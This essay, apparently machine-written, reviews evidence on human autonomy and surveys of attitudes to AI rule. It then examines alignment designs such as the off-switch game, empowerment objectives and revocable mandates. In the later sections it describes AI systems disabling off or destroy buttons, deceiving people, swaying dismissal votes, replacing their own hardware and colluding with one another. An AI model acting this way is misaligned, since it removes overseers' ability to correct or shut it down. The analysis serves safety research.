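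Evidence on perceived control and death is mixed. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* studied people in a country with a generous welfare state and found that perceived control and wealth were independently linked to mortality. But *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found no such link for perceived control among very old people. It also found signs that fatalism might protect them, perhaps because accepting limits helps when people can do little to change them. Both studies are correlational, and a low sense of control may be a result of illness as well as a cause.

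Many psychologists study autonomy using Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. Autonomy here means acting willingly, in ways you endorse, and it doesn't require independence or power. A nun can have it while obeying her abbess, if she does so gladly. A senator who votes as a blackmailer tells him lacks it despite his office. Surveys usually measure autonomy by asking people whether they feel free to decide how to live, which shows perceived control at most, so someone with little actual control could still score well.

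*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda, 2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with 12,906 people. The correlation between autonomy and wellbeing was 0.46, and it did not differ significantly between the two regions. This means that differences in one account for about a fifth of the differences in the other. But people usually rate both themselves, so a cheerful mood may raise both scores and inflate the correlation.

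A much larger 2024 meta-analysis by Gavin Slemp, James Field and colleagues, *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs*, covered 443,556 people in 881 samples. Those whose managers, teachers, parents or others supported their psychological needs tended to have better motivation, wellbeing and performance. Again, most of this evidence is correlational.

Some experiments have found similar but smaller effects. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* and found that giving people choices raised their interest in a task for its own sake by about 0.3 standard deviations. Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 73 studies of health programmes based on self-determination theory and found small improvements in mental and physical health.

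Comparisons between countries also link autonomy to well-being. In *What Is More Important for National Well-Being: Money or Autonomy?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer combined studies covering 420,599 people in 63 countries. People in more individualistic countries reported fewer symptoms such as anxiety and burnout, and a country's wealth predicted little once the researchers took individualism into account. But countries also differ in history, religion, government and how readily people admit to being anxious, so the study can't show that autonomy caused the difference.

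None of these studies tests collective self-government, which is what Marta lacks. Switzerland allows a rare comparison because its cantons, or regions, give citizens different rights to call referendums. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that, among more than 6,000 residents surveyed, those in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied with their lives. Foreigners, who couldn't vote but lived under the same laws, benefited less. Frey and Stutzer took this as a sign that people value taking part as well as the better laws that may result.

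But David Dorn, Justina Fischer and colleagues (2008) tested the claim with newer Swiss data in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* and found no robust link after accounting for cultural differences between regions. French- and German-speaking cantons differ in both satisfaction and referendum rights. Even the original result compared people with more and less democracy, all of whom could vote out their government.

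People who lose a job lose a role that gives them some influence over their lives. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same German men over several years and found that their satisfaction with life fell much more when they lost a job than the loss of income could explain. Following the same men gives stronger evidence than comparing different people, because it rules out the possibility that men who were always less happy were simply more likely to be unemployed.

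Losing a job also takes away status, company and a daily routine, so the studies can't show how much of the harm comes from losing control. Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, but enjoyed their days about as much because they spent more time on things they liked. Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. Retirement gave them a respectable reason for not working. If nobody under an AI guardian had to work, unemployment might carry no shame, and much of the harm might disappear.

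### When people do well without choosing

People also differ in how much they value choosing for themselves. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to about 100 children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose the type of puzzle, an experimenter chose for others, and the rest were told their mothers had chosen. White American children later spent the most free time on the puzzles when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian American children spent the most when they believed their mothers had chosen.

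Both groups spent more time on their own choice than on the experimenter's, so neither was happy to let just anyone decide. Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam (2008) found a similar pattern among Chinese children in *Who Makes the Choice?*, where having a choice mattered less to children who felt close to the adult deciding for them. An AI guardian might therefore affect people quite differently if they saw it as the mother Hinton describes rather than as a stranger. These experiments concerned small decisions, such as which puzzle to solve, and could not test how children would respond if their mothers decided for them for the rest of their lives.

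Choice can also be a burden. In Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), shoppers at a California grocery store passed a display of either 24 jams or six. More people stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jar, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found that the average effect of having more options was close to zero. Larger selections put people off in some studies and pleased them in others.

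The burden of choosing may be heavier when the decision is terrible. For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France doctors usually had. The American parents expressed more distress about how the decision was made. This supports letting someone else decide in some cases, but it doesn't show that people are better off when they can't take back the power to decide.

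Some people also adapt well to institutions that run much of their lives. Barbara Felton and Eva Kahana (1974) studied about 120 residents in three homes for older people. Those who thought other people controlled their daily affairs were better adjusted than those who thought they controlled these affairs themselves. Where staff make most decisions, residents may find it exhausting to fight them or to feel responsible for every disappointment. The study is correlational, and staff may have helped define a well-adjusted resident as one who caused little trouble.

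For their 1988 book, *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates*, Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino followed 133 men entering Canadian prisons. The men were often depressed and anxious on arrival, but their distress generally eased over the following months. Adapting to prison doesn't make prison good, and most of these men expected to leave. The Amish, whose churches regulate their clothing, technology and work, report being satisfied on average, according to *Most People Are Pretty Happy, but There Is Cultural Variation* by Robert Biswas-Diener, Joar Vittersø and Ed Diener (2005). But the Amish make their own rules, and adults choose whether to join.

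### Belief without power

A few experiments change what people believe about their control without changing the control itself. James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel (1970) gave 40 students ten six-second electric shocks. They told half the students that reacting quickly enough would cut the next ten shocks to three seconds. The others heard only that the shocks would be shorter. All 40 then received three-second shocks, however fast they reacted. Those who falsely believed they had control sweated less, a sign of lower stress.

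Perlmuter and Monty, in *Control*, concluded from experiments on people and animals that the "mere illusion of control" improves performance in many situations. This suggests that people might benefit from believing they are in control under a guardian like Tegmark's hidden protector, though it doesn't settle whether a false sense of control is worth having. But the experiments lasted about an hour, while a hidden protector would have to maintain the belief for a lifetime among people who could compare their experiences.

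People can also have control without noticing it. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes people and animals that stop trying after repeated failures, even when trying would now work. This could be a problem for Goertzel's Nanny when it handed back any power. People might need practice at making decisions and seeing them work before they used their new rights.

The main studies measured different things, as the table shows.

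| Evidence | What researchers changed or measured | Kind of control | Experiment or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and rats | Whether an action ended a shock | Actual | Experiment |
| Infant monkeys | Whether an action brought food and treats | Actual | Experiment |
| Students expecting shocks | A false belief about shortening them | Perceived | Experiment |
| Langer and Rodin | A talk and some small real choices | Both together | Experiment with one floor per condition |
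| Schulz | Who set the times of visits | Actual, separated from predictability | Experiment |
| Whitehall II | Workers' answers and managers' ratings | Both | Correlation |
| Surveys based on self-determination theory | Whether people feel they act willingly | Perceived | Correlation |
| Swiss cantons | Rights to call referendums | Actual and collective | Correlation |

### From nursing homes to a world of plenty

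Nursing homes and low-grade office jobs are poor models of an abundant world. Their residents and workers have troubles besides low control, including illness, tight budgets and bosses who may not care about them. A superintelligence could remove many of these troubles. No existing study can settle whether the harm that researchers link to low control would then shrink or vanish, or whether control would matter more because people would have fewer other things to strive for.

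Most people in the studies also remember running their own lives. An 80-year-old who moves into a care home has lost control that Marta never had. If the harm comes mainly from losing control, it would fall on the first generation under a guardian and fade as their grandchildren grew up. The infant monkeys are the best evidence against this, since they had never had control and still did worse without it. But the monkeys couldn't even influence when they were fed, and people under most of Tegmark's custodians would control far more than that.

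A guardian could also tailor conditions to each person. It might give one person hundreds of decisions and another very few, publish its plans so that nothing came as a surprise, and let everyone tend something that would die without them. Zoos already do this in a small way. Megan Owen, Ronald Swaisgood and colleagues (2005) studied two pandas at San Diego Zoo for *Enclosure Choice and Well-Being in Giant Pandas*. When keepers let the pandas move freely between their exhibit and an area out of public view, the animals showed less agitation and lower levels of a stress hormone. Two animals are a tiny sample, but the result fits the experiments on monkeys. The pandas seem to have benefited from having a choice, even though their keepers could take it away at any time.

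The experimental evidence therefore gives a guardian good reasons to leave people everyday choices, but much weaker reasons to let them overrule it. The benefits researchers have found come from experiments with plants, visits, puzzles and levers, all of which a benevolent dictator could provide. The closest evidence on political power comes from Swiss referendums, and their effect on happiness is doubtful. People who think humans should keep the power to remove an AI will have to rely mainly on other arguments, such as the risk that the AI is wrong.

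The studies also mostly measure mood, health and motivation, usually over weeks or a few years. They can't test for the loss of ability that Tocqueville predicted, which might take generations to appear.

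## How people judge being ruled or looked after by an AI

Psychologists have mostly studied how people fare with more or less control. Other researchers have studied what people want by polling them about AI, charging them to keep control of a decision, and asking whether they would swap their lives for more pleasant ones.

### Voting for a future

In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published answers from the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied his book. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's twelve scenarios they preferred. The institute published the results as charts it planned to keep updating, without written percentages, so there is no settled figure for how many people chose the benevolent dictator or the hidden protector.

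Such a figure would be a poor measure of public opinion anyway, because people took the survey after reading the book or because they cared enough about AI to find the website. If 40% of the public want superintelligence, and they are twice as likely as everyone else to fill in a survey about it, 57% of the answers will be in favour. A random sample of 14,866 people would be accurate to within about one percentage point, but adding more volunteers doesn't make them more typical of the public.

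Another problem is that the institute directed people to Conn's short summaries, which include how the inhabitants feel. Under the benevolent dictator "most people view this as a good thing", while the zookeeper's humans lament their fate. Someone who picks the dictator may just be picking the future with the happier people. Also, with twelve options, a scenario could come first with only 15% of the votes.

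### What people pay to decide for themselves

People might want to keep control of a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would, or because they value making it themselves. Economists have tried to separate these motives by measuring how much money people give up to stay in charge.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes an experiment in which pairs of people in Zurich, mostly students, played a game about running a project. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run it. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, and the two players prefer different ones. That person also decides how much effort to put in. Effort costs points, and an effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success. The principal can pass the decision to the other player, the agent. To do this, she names the least effort she would accept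 from him, and he takes over if he has already privately chosen at least that much.

In one of the ten games, success pays the principal 220 points under her favourite version and 190 under the agent's, and failure pays her 100 either way. An effort of E costs E²/100 points. The best she can do by herself is an effort of 60, which earns her on average

100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36 = 136 points.

If the agent runs the project with effort e, he bears the cost and the principal gets 100 + 0.9e on average, which is 136 when e is 40. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore hand over the decision to any agent willing to put in at least 40. One who insisted on 65 would turn down an average of up to 158 points to keep the decision and earn 136.

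A principal might also set a high minimum because she dislikes risk or cares how much the agent earns. To account for this, Bartling and his colleagues turned each principal's own choices into pairs of lotteries, one for keeping the decision and one for giving it up at the minimum she had set. Later they showed her the lotteries without saying where they came from, and asked what certain payment she would accept in place of each. If being in charge had no value in itself, she should have valued both lotteries in a pair equally. On average, people valued the lottery from giving up the decision 16.7% more. The final version of the paper, published in 2014, reports that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its usefulness.

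The premium rose with the amount of money at stake, and it was also higher when the two players' interests were closer together. This counts somewhat against the idea that people will gladly hand over decisions to an AI once it shares their goals. The agents were other students, though, and people may feel differently about deferring to a machine.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could win $20 by betting either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They had already estimated the chance of each answer being right. If they had always chosen the bet they thought more likely to win, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to do so.

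Since every participant was equally likely to face either question, people with accurate estimates would have backed themselves in half the bets. The rise from 50% to 56.4% therefore reflects overconfidence, and the excess above 56.4% reflects a wish for control. An AI guardian that corrects someone's inflated view of her chances helps her get what she wants. But when she backs herself for the sake of control, she already knows it costs her money and chooses it anyway. An AI that counted only her earnings would treat both as mistakes. In *The Control Premium*, an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) comment that it isn't clear that money given up for control should count as a loss of welfare.

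In that version, people also differed in how much they would pay for control. The average premium among its 108 participants at the University of Delaware was between $0.62 and $1.19 on a $20 bet, depending on the estimation method, but the most common premium was zero. By the stricter estimate, 18 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule paid to keep control, and six paid to avoid it. When the two bets looked equally good, most people bet on themselves. When one looked better by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took it.

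A superintelligence would often be better by far more than 20 points. On this evidence, most people would let it choose their medicines or plan their journeys, and a few would be relieved to. The premiums in both experiments are small compared with what such an AI might offer, since a judge who made someone 20% better off would more than make up for the average principal's premium in Zurich.

But the participants were pricing one decision at a time, and they kept control of the rest of their lives. People who pay a fund manager to invest their savings would want much more money before they gave up the right to dismiss him, and some would refuse any amount. Neither experiment involved giving up such a right, so multiplying a 16.7% premium by the number of decisions in a lifetime would not give the price of accepting a guardian.

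People can be much readier to delegate if they keep even a little say. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts and offered them an imperfect algorithm's predictions. People were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. An AI guardian could take advantage of this. If a token adjustment is enough to make people comfortable, their comfort is very weak evidence of how much power they have.

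### Who would leave the machine

Nozick expected people to refuse a machine that would give them a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences, and most do. Weijers gave students a version of this choice for his 2014 paper, and 84% chose real life. But he points out that some of them may just prefer the life they already have.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He told students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to go back to their real lives. Among students told nothing about those lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. Among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed, as did half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

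If contact with reality mattered most to people, nearly everyone should have chosen to return to it. Attachment to the familiar life is a good explanation for why so many didn't, but it can't be the whole explanation, because about half the students who knew nothing about their real lives were willing to give up everything they had ever known to return to them. Some may have been curious, or may have assumed that reality would be much the same. The groups were small and the question was hypothetical, so differences of a few points between groups aren't meaningful.

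Weijers tried to remove the effect of attachment to a familiar life. He described a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in the experience machine and half in reality, and asked students which life would be best for the stranger from now on. This time 55% chose the machine. The students were also now choosing for someone else, so the change can't be put down to attachment alone. People may be readier to recommend comfort to a stranger than to accept it themselves, and this may also be true of people who design an AI guardian for others.

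How the pleasure is produced also makes a difference. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about seven in ten people refused the machine, but roughly half would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and nearly nine in ten would take one that improved how well they functioned. These people would accept a lot of artificial help as long as they could go on living in the world and got better at doing so.

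The experiments concern reality rather than power, but they bear on Marta's case because they reveal an attachment to the familiar. This attachment would count against a guardian among people today, who live in societies that at least partly govern themselves, but in its favour among Marta's neighbours, who would judge it after a lifetime under its care.

Researchers could reduce the influence of people's existing habits by asking which of two worlds they would choose for a child not yet born. De Brigard's prison version suggests that the answer would depend on the alternative. A parent in a peaceful democracy might reject an AI guardian that a parent in a war zone would accept immediately.

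### AI in office

Surveys about AI in government address power more directly. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described the AI and its benefits but also one drawback, either that the government would come to depend on the AI and lose the human ability to do the job, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

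After each description, people rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.14 for human officials. Descriptions of AI that mentioned only its benefits raised the average by 0.36 points, but also raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. When the description included a drawback, the average rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, trust fell below its level under human officials, and around two-thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI.

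A custodial AI would have at least two of these drawbacks, because people could not do without it or overrule it. The results suggest that people can welcome good service and still notice that they have less control, and that they mind much more once someone explains why. Wuttke and his colleagues expect a similar pattern over time, as early successes lead governments to use more AI and people learn more about it.

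The experiment probably overstates the effect of AI itself. No participants read a matching paragraph about the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be baffling and hard to challenge, so some of the change may be a reaction to bad news of any kind. Participants also answered right after reading a few sentences, which is different from living with a system for years. They already felt some loss of control before any AI appeared, since 4.14 is slightly above the middle of the scale. That supports Barnett's point that ordinary people have little control to lose.

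In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the German population, to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years, from −100 (very negative) to +100 (very positive). "Makes political decisions" scored −50.2, the fifth lowest of 71 statements. The table shows how ratings fell as the AI moved from helping people to deciding for them.

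| In ten years, AI ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| improves our health | +23.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +16.0 |
| improves the security of people | +12.4 |
| determines the construction and infrastructure of our cities | +7.7 |
| controls food production | −0.4 |
| decides on medical treatments | −15.1 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | −21.9 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −43.3 |
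| can no longer be controlled by humans | −45.8 |
| makes political decisions | −50.2 |
| supervises our private life | −50.6 |

People liked an AI that diagnoses illness but disliked one that decides on the treatment. They objected to surveillance at home far more than in public. An AI guardian that provided health and safety without running politics or monitoring people's private lives would avoid much of what they objected to most. When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI regulation should focus on, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, far more than chose any other option.

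These ratings were quick reactions and shouldn't be given too much weight. The statement that AI "destroys humanity" scored −43.4, slightly better than an AI that makes political decisions. Hardly anyone can have meant that they would rather die than be governed by an AI. More likely, respondents gave low scores to anything that sounded bad, and some may have rated extinction less harshly because they didn't believe it would happen. The ratings therefore can't show how people would choose between custody and extinction, which is the choice Hinton's defence of his AI mothers depends on.

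Americans also want a say over the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, of whom 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The reasons against development that got the most support were about extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, chose the wording and explained the key terms before people answered. But the condition that most of them accepted includes "controllable", and an AI that nobody can remove would fail it even if it was safe.

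In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 75% in China, 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% of people in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States were against.

These answers probably reflect people's opinions of their politicians as well as of AI. Someone who believes her parliament is corrupt may prefer an algorithm without wanting one that nobody can remove. The question also left the remaining members in place, and they could presumably vote the algorithm out, so supporting the proposal falls short of accepting an AI guardian.

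In an experiment on the European Union, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020, *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*) asked 572 people to judge decisions by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People thought politicians and AI working together would produce results as good as politicians alone, but they considered decisions by AI alone less legitimate. A preference for limiting AI's independence also appears outside politics. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*) asked 376 people to prioritize six qualities of a well-functioning AI, and they gave agency a low priority.

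Tegmark's poll asked about entire futures, but its respondents were volunteers. The national surveys have better samples, but they asked about a few seats in parliament, a tax office or a regulation. To find out what people think of custody, researchers could describe the same comfortable life to two random groups and tell only one that voters can dismiss the AI. If the groups rated their futures alike, critics of custody could no longer claim that most people object to losing that power. If the group that wasn't told rated its future much lower, researchers could add longer lives or more money to the description and see how much it took to change people's minds.

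## Designs for a powerful AI that leaves humans real choices

Even if surveys showed that most people would give up some comfort to keep the power to dismiss an AI, someone would still have to design an AI that left them that power, or at least choices that mattered.

### Help that follows stable rules

In 2009 Yudkowsky asked how something much stronger than people could help them without taking over their lives. His essay *Free to Optimize* starts with judges, who often follow old decisions even when they know more than the judges who made those decisions. The usual explanation is that people need to know how courts will rule before they can sign contracts and make plans. On this view, the law aims to give people predictable surroundings in which to improve their own futures, rather than to make the world perfect.

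He thinks help can go wrong if it is so strong that results no longer depend on what people choose, or if people trust it so much that they stop using their own strength, as some heirs to large fortunes do.

For example, suppose an AI aims to ensure that you have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Your work made no difference to the total, even though you seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Now suppose the AI gives you $1 million whatever you do. You end up with $1,999,750, and everything you earned added to your total. The second AI gives you 4,000 times as much money but leaves you more control over your future.

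The top-up works like a welfare payment that the state cuts by a dollar for every dollar the recipient earns. One reader of the essay suggested comparing what the AI would do if you worked more with what it would do if you worked less. By that test, a very generous AI can still leave people in charge of their lives, provided its help doesn't shrink as they try harder.

An AI could keep people making an effort by hiding its help, as Tegmark's hidden protector does. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He prefers a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use. People design aeroplanes around gravity instead of hoping to be spared, because they know how it works and that it makes no exceptions. An AI might similarly stop infections from killing anyone but still let badly designed bridges fall down.

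Another reader objected that the improvements people want may be too complicated to work like gravity. "Nobody may start a plague" is easy to say, but applying it requires judging which experiments it forbids. If an AI makes those judgements, people live under a ruler again. A commenter on the essay proposed limiting the entire body of law to what one person could read in a month. That would help, but shorter laws leave more for the judge to decide.

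Stable rules also stay in place when they are wrong. An amendment process could let people correct them, but then it matters who can make amendments and whether the AI has to accept them. Yudkowsky's design protects people's choices within the rules but doesn't give people control over the rules.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

An AI might leave people in control because it doesn't know exactly what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this with an AI whose plan might be good or bad for a person. The AI can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

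Suppose the person will either gain 10 points from the plan or lose 10, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI is 60% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If it waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which is worth 6 points on average. The AI is trying to do what is best for her, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. The table shows how this reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain.

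| How sure the AI is that the plan is good | Acts without asking | Asks a person who never errs | Asks a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If p is the AI's confidence that the plan is good (at least one half), and e is how often the person decides wrongly, waiting beats acting by

10 × (1 − p − e).

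The AI therefore waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for an AI whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve. The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where σ² measures how uncertain the AI is, μ is its best estimate of the plan's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules its best guess. E[π′] measures how closely her decisions track the plan's real value. As the AI learns, σ² shrinks towards zero. If she sometimes makes mistakes, this leaves only the negative term, and the AI does better by ignoring her. The conclusion that deference depends on both the AI's doubts and human error doesn't require a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the AI's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends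 on five statistics.

Sometimes the AI should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might consider every adult a toddler. Suppose its chance of being wrong about what people want starts at 40% and halves each year. After two years, it would stop deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time. It might stop sooner if it could learn what people want from sources other than their use of the switch, which the model assumes it can't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

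Designers could keep the AI unsure by making it discount evidence, but this makes it less useful. In simulations, the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions available to the AI, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

Another remedy is to count being asked as one of the things people want. If being asked were worth 2 points to the person in the table, an AI that was 99% sure would wait, since 8.9 + 2 is more than 9.8. But if the plan could gain or lose her 1,000 points, waiting would leave her 90 points worse off on average, and the extra 2 points wouldn't change the AI's decision, so she would keep her say only over small matters. Treating her right to decide as a side constraint would avoid this, because the AI would then have to ask however sure it was.

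### Objectives that raise people's options

Instead of guessing what people want, an AI could try to increase what they are able to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

E = max I(a; s′).

Here a is the person's action, s′ is the state that follows, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that the action gives about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Someone facing four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors lead to the same room, she has none. If she has two doors to different rooms but ends up in the wrong room one time in ten, she has about half a bit. Guaranteed meals add nothing to her empowerment, so an AI with this objective would do more than keep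 her safe and fed.

Empowerment is hard to calculate, so researchers approximate it. Du and colleagues (2020) measured how varied the final states were when a person acted at random, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch that is predictable enough and then stop. The programmer skips the routine typing but still makes the important design decisions.

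Helping one person can hurt another. For example, a robot that clears your corridor by stacking boxes against your neighbour's door gives you more options but leaves your neighbour with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that learns to increase one user's empowerment in a space shared with a bystander, and finds that the assistant can disempower the bystander even in a very simple setting.

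Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers everyone. They measure a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over every goal g she might have, and V(g) is her chance of achieving it if she tries. Squaring the chances rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has none. The AI then tries to keep the sum of 2^(−W) over all people as low as possible, now and in the future. People with very little power contribute most to this sum, so the AI has the strongest reason to help them.

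A version of this objective was tested in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the objective can produce useful help without any information about the person's goal, though the test involved only one simulated person and one door.

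Heitzig and Potham also worked out on paper what such an AI would do in other situations. It would label its buttons honestly, limit the number of options to avoid overwhelming people, and ask for confirmation. In one example, where a person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, it asks her to confirm twice before obeying.

Other results are less reassuring, because the more people depended on this AI, the less able they would be to stop it. Suppose people have 100 options with the AI's help, and there is a 1% chance at each step that they would destroy it if they could. The AI would usually let them pause it but would disable the destroy button, because destroying it would mean permanently losing its help. If that chance were only 0.1%, the AI would leave the destroy button working if people could keep at least 92 of their 100 options without the AI's help. If they would have only about one option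 left, it would disable the pause button too.

The AI might also lie. In another example, each of two people does best to cooperate if they expect the other not to. The AI gets its best score by convincing each that the other won't cooperate, so that both do. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising such false beliefs. They think the approach might be safer than giving an AI ordinary goals, but they want independent researchers to look for ways it could fail.

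The formula includes a safeguard for minorities. If two people have two options each, no increase in one person's options can justify taking away the other's choice. But this protects people only against one other person's gain. With four people, the AI would take away one person's choice if that gave each of the others four options, because the sum it minimizes would fall from 2 to 1.75. In a world of billions, it could nearly always find enough people who would benefit to justify taking away someone's choice. A right to a minimum of choice would have to be added as a separate constraint.

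The measure also counts options that nobody wants. Suppose a woman can reach four places, and the AI can open one of two doors for her. One leads to eight empty storerooms and the other to her sister's room. The AI opens the door to the storerooms because that gives her twelve options instead of five. Heitzig and Potham consider giving more weight to more plausible goals, but then someone has to choose the weights. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also seeks a fair total of power across people and over time, and it likewise defines power as the ability to bring about any conditions a person might happen to desire.

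One advantage of counting unwanted options is that it gives an AI a reason to provide choices people may want later. Marta doesn't want a say in how her town is run, so an AI that only served her wishes would have no reason to give her one, even though she or her daughter might want it later.

### Mandates that people can revoke

All these designs let the AI decide how much power people have. Under a revocable mandate, people would give an AI authority over certain matters for a fixed term and could take it back. That right would be hard to enforce against an AI far stronger than they are.

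People would need information about how well the AI was governing, some of it from sources the AI didn't control. They would also need to be able to vote without the AI steering the result. Suppose 55% of voters want to dismiss the AI, and it persuades one in ten of those voters to keep it. Only 49.5% would then vote for dismissal, and the AI would stay. If its mandate ended unless two-thirds voted to renew it, the AI would have to win over about four in ten of its opponents. That would be harder, but a superintelligence might still manage it.

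For a vote to dismiss the AI to work, people would have to be able to switch it off and live without it. Its computers could need a new code every year from people in several countries to keep running. Everyone could also spend a week each year running hospitals, farms and power stations without the AI, giving up about 2% of its services. In Heitzig and Potham's example, this practice would give the AI more reason to leave the destroy button working, because people would lose less by using it.

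A sufficiently powerful AI could deceive the people with the codes or replace the computers, so these measures are enough by themselves only while the AI is too weak to get around them. They are most useful in those early years, when people can see whether it gives up power on request and correct it if it doesn't. After that, people can remove the AI only if its objective makes it respect their right to do so, even when it thinks they are making a mistake. Goertzel's plan for a handover has the same weakness.

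Several AIs of similar strength could help by enforcing each other's dismissal, as long as they didn't make a deal with one another.

### Who may define a good life

Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish, and they ask who has the standing to define flourishing. They list individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions, or some combination. They don't choose one, but they argue strongly against a single central authority. They think any central definition "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism" because what makes a life good depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs.

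Under one proposal, communities would add their own rules to general-purpose models. A school, a religious group or a professional body could write a set of values, and members who disagreed could copy it, change it and leave. Independent auditors would check whether a model upheld its stated values.

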